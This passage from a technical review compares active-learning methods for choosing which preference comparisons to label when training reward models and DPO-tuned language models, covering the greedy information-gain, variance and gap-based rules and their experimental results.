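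More simply, Kirsch and colleagues added random noise to the logarithm of each item's individual score before ranking. This amounts to drawing items with probabilities that rise with their scores, and it took no longer than plain ranking. On a pool with four copies of every digit, it was almost as accurate as the greedy method, and more accurate once they tuned the amount of randomness. The random method used batches of ten, but the greedy method had to use batches of five because larger ones took too long.

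They also tracked how scores changed as labels arrived one at a time. After about 50 labels, images that had started in the top 1 per cent tended to rank low, because the model had by then seen similar ones. Early in training, a fixed ranking therefore goes out of date quickly. But once the model had 120 labels and was 93 per cent accurate, choosing the next 50 images from a fixed ranking worked as well as rescoring after every label. A developer could probably start with small batches and enlarge them later.

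The randomised rule has no guarantee comparable to $1 - 1/e$. Its success suggests that most of the greedy method's advantage on these pools came from avoiding near-copies, which a batch can do without being close to optimal.

### Choosing comparisons of text

Preference labels are noisier than image labels, and raters typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. In 2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* found that choosing comparisons by their individual information gains under an ensemble was no better than choosing them at random. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attributed this result to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches.

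Their own method trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. It scores each comparison by its individual information gain, plus a bonus if its prompt is unlike those already chosen. They tested it on recorded human comparisons of summaries. It needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to fit the human preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68 per cent fewer on news articles. It also did better than randomised scores of the kind Kirsch and colleagues proposed.

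The greedy guarantee doesn't cover this method, although the method adds one comparison at a time. Within a batch, the information gains stay fixed and only the bonus changes. A prompt's bonus falls when a prompt within a certain distance of it joins the batch, and that distance differs from prompt to prompt. The same prompts can therefore have a different total score if they join in a different order, so the scores aren't marginal gains of any objective.

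Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of their eight selection rules, using three language models. A simulated rater provided up to 1,000 labels per round from a pool of 20,000. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. After each round, the team trained a small network on fixed text embeddings and tested it on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how well it ranked the responses and how good its top choice was, according to the simulated rater.

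Two versions of D-optimal selection did better and varied less across five runs than the baselines, which included entropy sampling and joint information gain from *BatchBALD*. Only one version counted the comparisons from earlier rounds. D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Letting raters compare responses to different prompts helped in most cases, and helped entropy sampling most.

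This is good evidence for the determinant as an objective, but not for the greedy algorithm, because Shen and colleagues ranked the pool only once. Their ranking does account for redundancy in one way. The derivative they rank by is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z ,$$

where $z$ is the comparison's feature difference, $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and $M$ is the sum of $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ over the entire pool. This quantity is high for comparisons unlike the rest of the pool. If a comparison has 100 exact copies in the pool, it can't exceed $1/100$ for any of them.

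So the ranking avoids common types of comparison from the start, which may explain why it worked without updating the scores. But it can avoid them too much. If half of the pool were copies of one comparison, the ranking would probably never choose any of them. The greedy algorithm would choose one as soon as its gain was the largest, then lower the value of the others.

### Zhao and Jun's objection to variance

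D-optimal selection and variance reduction both aim to make predictions less uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that a developer may only need to know which response is better. Variance determines the width of the interval of plausible reward differences, but even a wide interval settles the preference if it excludes zero.

Suppose one comparison has an estimated reward difference of 3, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5, and another has an estimate of 0.1, with an interval from $-0.4$ to 0.6. A rule that selects the widest interval for labelling would choose the first comparison, whose interval is five times as wide. But the first response in that comparison is already very likely to be the better one, while either response in the second comparison could still be better.

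Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the comparison with the largest

$$w - |\hat r| ,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward difference and $w$ is half the width of its interval. The score is $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$ for the first comparison and $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ for the second, so the rule chooses the second. A positive score means that the interval still contains zero. The rule is greedy in the everyday sense, but its scores depend on the answers so far and aren't marginal gains of a submodular objective.

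Their Theorem 5 shows how much this can matter for $d$ comparisons with perpendicular feature vectors, where a label on one gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 for every comparison except the last, where it is $\varepsilon < 1/4$. Raters can label the same comparison many times, and the aim is to identify the better response in every pair.

An interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ labels. A comparison with true difference $\Delta$ therefore needs about $1/\Delta^2$ labels before its interval excludes zero. The rule based on width keeps all the intervals at similar widths, so every comparison gets about as many labels as the hardest one. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling a comparison once its interval excludes zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the totals are

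$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for width}, \qquad d + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for their rule}.$$

With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is consistent with the greedy theorem. Spreading the labels evenly is very nearly the best way to gain information about all $d$ weights, but most of that information doesn't help settle the one remaining preference.

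Zhao and Jun also give an algorithm that divides the labelling budget among comparisons, as the optimal designs for information gain do. It aims to minimise the largest ratio of a comparison's variance to its squared reward difference. If no true reward difference exceeds 3, the main term in its label count is within a factor of 2.8 of a lower bound for any method, ignoring fixed constants and logarithms. To make the proof work, the algorithm collects a second set of answers to the comparisons it chose and trains only on those, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

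### Tests on Anthropic's comparisons

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on recorded human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They froze a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained only a linear last layer, and added 50 labels at a time. They compared the rule with random selection, uncertainty sampling (which picks the smallest estimated reward difference), a threshold rule called selective sampling, choosing the widest interval, and D-optimal selection. They averaged accuracy on held-out comparisons over 50 runs.

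Zhao and Jun's rule was consistently more accurate than the baselines. D-optimal selection did well early on but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to their rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown of D-optimal selection to its not using the raters' answers. However, their formula for it weights each comparison by its estimated $p(1-p)$, which does depend on the answers, so the cause is less clear.

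The next experiment tested whether the trained reward models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a Qwen2.5 model wrote eight responses, and each reward model chose one. Two larger reward models judged the choices. At three labelling budgets, Zhao and Jun's rule did better on average than all five baselines, according to both judges. Its advantage was clearest over selective sampling and less clear over D-optimal selection. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so some of these advantages are uncertain.

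The size of these advantages is hard to interpret because Zhao and Jun divide each one by the baseline's improvement over a random response. If a random response scores 1.0, the baseline's choice 1.2 and their choice 1.3, they report a 50 per cent improvement. The percentage can therefore be large when the baseline is barely better than a random response.

The features were fixed in this experiment, so D-optimal selection nearly met the conditions of the greedy theorem. A rule without the guarantee still produced more accurate reward models. This is probably because D-optimal selection does not directly optimize accuracy, which here measures only how often the model picks the response the rater preferred.

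### The case for width

A reward model usually has to do more than pick the better response in pairs like those in the pool. Suppose the developer knows that responses 1 and 3 each beat response 2 by between 0.5 and 5.5. The developer may still have no idea whether response 1 or response 3 is better. Zhao and Jun point out that one can always form more pairs from the available responses, so the developer could add this pair to the pool. The developer can't do this with responses that the language model will write only after further training.

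Narrower intervals help with any such later prediction. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal selection partly because the developer doesn't have to specify which predictions matter. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of a reward difference, so a difference of 5.5 affects the language model's training much more than one of 0.5. Rewards therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how often raters prefer each response.

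Settling every preference can also waste labels on pairs where a mistake matters little. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Zhao and Jun's rule uses about half of its 200 labels on one comparison. Raters would choose the better response in that pair only 52.5 per cent of the time, and picking the wrong one lowers the reward by just 0.1. If two responses were exactly equal, no number of labels would settle the preference, and the theory assumes that no such pairs exist.

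Ignoring interval width altogether is worse. In a simulated test, Zhao and Jun created 100 comparisons with 15 features. Sixty had large reward differences, and the other 40 had small ones and pointed in nearly the same direction. They counted how many estimated differences were larger than their uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other method because it used most of its labels on the 40 close comparisons and left wide intervals elsewhere. The algorithm that divides the budget into shares did best at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. But 20,000 labels is 200 per comparison, far more than a developer would normally buy.

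Zhao and Jun's rule is probably the better choice if the reward model will only choose among responses similar to those in the pool. If developers will use the reward model to train a language model, or don't yet know how they will use it, the case for reducing variance or maximising information gain is stronger.

### Simulated and human labels in robot control

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested information gain with several estimates of uncertainty. They used simulated robot control tasks, where each label indicates which of two short movement sequences is better. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets a neural reward model's weights vary along only 200 directions and keeps a Gaussian posterior over their positions along those directions. After each label, it updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, which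 treats the model as approximately linear near the current estimate.

Each of the 12 tasks had a pool of 150,000 comparisons and a limit of 60 labels, plus eight initial ones. Simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and a method that samples the last layer's weights from their posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). They ran each method both with comparisons chosen one at a time by information gain and with comparisons chosen at random.

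They scored each method by how well it predicted 3,000 held-out comparisons over the whole run. The table gives the average advantage of information gain over random selection on this score.

| Method | Advantage over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
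| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With labels selected by information gain, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble and more than 0.2 higher than dropout and the Laplace approximation. It scored about the same as MCMC but took 12 minutes instead of 780. Selecting by information gain instead of at random added only 0.01, so PreferenceEKF with random labels would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with selected ones. A developer with a poor learning method could therefore gain more by improving the method than by improving the selection.

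The objective also made a difference. When Zhou and Biyik chose comparisons by the models' disagreement or by entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor MCMC did better than with comparisons chosen at random.

Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with crowd-sourced human labels on the same 12 tasks. No method predicted the labels well, and none did better with information gain than with random selection. They suggest that the raters had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. The information gain calculation also assumes that all answers come from one reward function. If they don't, a comparison may look informative when the answer mostly depends on which rater gives it.

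Melo and colleagues found gains with recorded human comparisons of text, as did Zhao and Jun, so human labels don't always remove the benefit. But the result is a reason to be cautious about Shen and colleagues' findings, because their simulated rater had a single consistent set of preferences.

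## Experiments that score the language model trained on the chosen labels

A developer who buys comparisons usually wants a better language model, and a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee one. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found an example in *ActiveUltraFeedback* when they needed an automatic source of labels. A Skywork reward model scored higher than the language model they eventually chose as a judge on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses. But the language models they trained on the Skywork labels were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's labels. A selection rule is therefore worth testing by training a language model on the labels it picks.

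The main experiments of this kind train the language model with DPO. They use existing labels or simulated raters, so none measures the effect of collecting new human labels.

### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a large gap

Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts and collected responses from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two responses, and a large language model scored both from 1 to 5 to decide which was better. The rules relied on an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen reward model, and the team retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts. They then trained a language model with eight billion parameters and, separately, a reward model on the chosen pairs.

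InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, according to the ensemble. Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from its uncertainty interval, picks the response with the highest draw, and repeats the process to find a second, so it tends to pair two good responses. The fixed Qwen rule always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's response as better.

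| Rule | Average score of the preferred response | Average gap to the rejected response | Language-model gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Fixed Qwen rule | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The language-model gain is the average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. Random selection beat InfoMax on all four. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2. InfoMax's lead there is 0.019, which is within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

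InfoMax measures uncertainty by the width of the interval for the preference probability, which favours pairs with similar predicted rewards. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is uncertain by 1 in either direction. If the predicted difference is 0, the preference probability could be from 0.27 to 0.73, a width of 0.46. If the predicted difference is 3, the range is 0.88 to 0.98, a width of 0.10. The second pair's reward difference would need to be almost three times as uncertain for the pair to rank as high as the first.

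The rule also often chose responses from small, older models, so even the preferred responses were mediocre on average. Melikidze and colleagues attribute these choices to the models' erratic quality, which makes their rewards hard to predict. But mediocre responses can't be the only problem, because double Thompson sampling, which also has small gaps, chose excellent responses and did almost as badly.

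This experiment tests uncertainty as an objective but not greedy batch selection, because InfoMax scores each prompt separately and has no term for redundancy across prompts. The experiment also required one labelled pair for every prompt under every rule, so no rule could save labels by skipping prompts similar to earlier ones.

DeltaUCB's advantage for the language model is fairly convincing. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, its average gain was 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random selection. DeltaUCB and a similar rule also did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. However, about two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead in the table comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. Its advantage for the reward model is doubtful, because its average over five seeds was 0.282,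 almost the same as the single result for random selection.

Random selection also did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets. The size of DeltaUCB's advantage therefore depends partly on the training method.

### Random selection in online training

In online DPO, the language model writes new responses as it learns, and each round's comparisons come from these. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection in this setting. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps.

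Their active rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy. From these it selects the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The rule does not greedily maximise information gain, and its second step favours pairs that the model already ranks confidently.

The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three seeds each. The judge provided the labels and measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six that used a GPT-5 model as the judge, where the difference was 3 to 19 percentage points. For example, with GPT-5 as the judge, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters won 54.7 per cent of comparisons after random selection and 49.0 per cent after active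 selection.

Win rates can be misleading, so Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one run with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 steps, but the reward model acting as judge still gave the trained model a win rate above 70 per cent.

Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent such collapses. In three harmlessness settings, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random selection but changed by less than 1 point with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest active selection may make fragile training more stable. But on instruction following, a Llama model lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. The evidence for a stabilising effect is weak, because with only three seeds, one collapse can produce an average loss of this size.

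Active selection took 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, against 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes could be worthwhile if human labels were expensive and the chosen ones were better, so the win rates are a stronger argument against this rule than its computing time. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above seven billion parameters, so active selection might still help with other rules or larger models.

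DeltaUCB also selects pairs with large gaps, but with the opposite result. One likely reason is that its gaps come from a separate ensemble, not from the language model in training. The DPO gradient for a pair is proportional to the difference between the label and the model's predicted probability. This difference is 0.05 if the model already gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95, and 0.5 if it rates the two responses equally. At the start of DPO training, the implicit rewards are all zero, so the difference is 0.5 for every pair, however large a gap the ensemble predicts. The language model can therefore learn a lot from DeltaUCB's pairs but may learn little from pairs it already ranks confidently.

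The pools differ too. Melikidze and colleagues included responses from much larger models than the one they trained. When they restricted the pool to responses from the 15 largest models, their other gap-seeking rule did substantially worse, so a wide range of quality appears to matter. Oh and colleagues' responses all came from the small model being trained, which limits how large the real gaps in quality can be.

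### Conflicting results for coverage of gradients

ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, gives more direct evidence on greedy selection for a log determinant, since it builds each batch this way from gradients of the language model. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions, with models of two to seven billion parameters. In each round, the language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each selection method chose 50 of them. A reward model trained on human preferences labelled the pairs and later scored the trained models' responses to 100 prompts.

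ActiveDPO produced higher average rewards than random selection and two other active methods across models and tasks. Lin and colleagues say that methods tend to perform alike when labels are very noisy or models are larger. When they used Llama 2, ActiveDPO's advantage mostly disappeared by the last round. A rule based on large reward gaps, like Oh and colleagues', did worse than random selection on that model.

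Vu and colleagues then compared their own method with ActiveDPO and found much less favourable results for ActiveDPO. They trained three newer models for six rounds, with 300 labels per round from simulated raters. The table shows the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts. APO is an earlier method that selects pairs by their uncertainty in a feature space.

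| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | Vu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

On this dataset and two others, ActiveDPO had a lower average reward than random selection in seven of nine settings, tied in one and did better in one. Vu and colleagues' method, which multiplies each gradient by the expected disagreement between the language model and the rater, did better than the others in all nine.

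The Llama average combines two scores that moved in opposite directions. With random selection, the model scored 3.79 on its weaker goal and 12.75 on its stronger one. With Vu and colleagues' method, the scores were 7.66 and 9.76. Their model was more balanced, but a developer who cared mainly about the stronger goal would prefer random selection.

The 63 per cent guarantee applies to every batch that ActiveDPO or Vu and colleagues' method chooses greedily, but ActiveDPO mostly did worse than random selection, while Vu and colleagues' method did better. ActiveDPO is designed to choose sets that cover the gradients better than random sets do. If it did so here, the extra coverage didn't help the language model in most of these settings.

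### Differences in design

Several differences between the two papers could explain why ActiveDPO did well in one and badly in the other. Vu and colleagues count a judgement of one pair on one goal as a label. ActiveDPO and APO needed judgements on every goal for each pair they chose, so on PKU-SafeRLHF the 300 labels in each round covered only 150 pairs. Random selection and Vu and colleagues' method could spread the same number of labels over up to 300 pairs. Lin and colleagues had only one goal, so ActiveDPO didn't have this handicap in their experiments.

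The accounting can't explain everything, because APO had the same handicap and scored 2.4 points higher than ActiveDPO on the Llama model. That gap could partly be chance. Vu and colleagues report the spread across three evaluation seeds, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

The training settings also differed. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times that of Vu and colleagues, and they compressed gradients to 8,192 numbers after finding that smaller vectors made ActiveDPO worse. Vu and colleagues used 4,096. If they also used this size for ActiveDPO, they may have put it at a disadvantage. Neither paper varies these settings in a way that would show which one caused the conflict.

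We probably can't conclude much from the other two datasets in Vu and colleagues' comparison, because the simulated labels are too noisy. The simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward model's raw scores as the rewards. On these datasets the scores are mostly between 0 and 1 (the paper's tables show them multiplied by 100). In one example, a user asks whether a banana or a cabbage is clothing. The correct answer, that neither is, scores 0.81 for following the instruction, and "Banana is clothing" scores 0.16, so the simulated raters prefer the correct answer only 66 per cent of the time.

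Many pairs are much closer. If two scores differ by 0.02, the higher-scoring response wins 50.5 per cent of the time. No selection rule can gain much from labels this close to random, and on these two datasets the methods' average rewards differed by less than one point on the 100-point scale. Scores on PKU-SafeRLHF vary far more. In one example, two bare refusals differ by 1.98 in helpfulness, so the higher-scoring one has an 88 per cent chance of winning.

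Kveton and colleagues report another favourable result, using a different measure. They selected from 5,000 prompts, each with two responses and an existing label, and trained Llama and Phi-3 models with DPO. They then tested how well the trained models distinguished preferred from rejected responses in the same pool, but didn't score any text the models wrote.

One version of their method uses labels collected in advance to decide which comparisons to train on. It was clearly the best method on the size of the margin between preferred and rejected responses and on the likelihood of the labels. The version that chooses which new labels to collect was merely among the best three of five methods, and only with larger samples. The pattern was least clear for accuracy, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to the many responses of similar quality.

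Their selection worked better in a simulation where the assumptions held, with fixed image features and a linear model. The version that uses existing labels needed less than a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same worst-case error. The version for new labels never had a higher worst-case error than random selection. The contrast suggests that the method loses some of its benefit with a real language model, though the two tests also use different measures.

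### Which explanations the experiments support

Melikidze and colleagues' results count against noisy labels on close pairs as the main cause of InfoMax's failure, although noise is an obvious candidate, especially since Zhao and Jun argue that close pairs are the most informative to label. If InfoMax's labels had been mostly noise, the reward model should have suffered too, yet it did about as well as with random selection. A better explanation is that DPO needs a clear difference between the two responses to learn which features to imitate. Double Thompson sampling chose pairs with even smaller gaps and hurt both models, so noise may matter more for its pairs. Having several raters judge the same close pairs would distinguish the two explanations, because more reliable labels should solve the problem if noise is the cause.

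Oh and colleagues suggest instead that the responses a modern language model writes during training are already varied enough for a random sample to cover what matters. This fits the image experiments, in which greedy selection had its clearest advantage on a pool full of near-copies. However, Oh and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of their pools. Melikidze and colleagues did, but their comparison used only a gap-seeking rule, so it can't show whether random selection improves relative to active selection as a pool becomes more diverse.

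DeltaUCB did about as well as a rule that used the judge's scores for all 30 responses, so the ensemble evidently predicted rewards well enough to find large gaps, but its uncertainty estimates may still have been poor. To test them, a researcher could keep the InfoMax rule and replace the ensemble with one whose uncertainty better predicts its errors. None of these papers reports that comparison.

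The best-supported explanation is that the objectives don't measure what a language model gains from a label. The fixed Qwen rule gave the largest gain for the language model and by far the smallest for the reward model, although both were trained on the same kind of pairs, so comparisons that are good for training a language model can be poor for training a reward model. ActiveDPO's losses on PKU-SafeRLHF also support this explanation, since the labels there were fairly reliable and the method was designed to avoid redundant gradients.

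Vu and colleagues' improvement over ActiveDPO is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. They weighted gradients by expected disagreement, tracked coverage separately for each goal, and allowed each label to cover a single goal. Their ablations don't separate these changes. Comparing ActiveDPO with and without the disagreement weight, with the same pairs and goals available to both versions, would show how much the weight contributes.

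### Published pipelines

In their review of earlier work, Melikidze and colleagues describe no pipeline from a large developer that selects comparisons by greedy information gain or variance reduction. The open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on comparisons from pipelines that generate several responses, have a judge score them, and apply the same pairing rule to every prompt. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs with one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model, as in the fixed Qwen rule.

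The review does not cover all industry practice. Companies that see human preference data as a competitive advantage have little reason to publish how they choose it, so some may use greedy selection privately.
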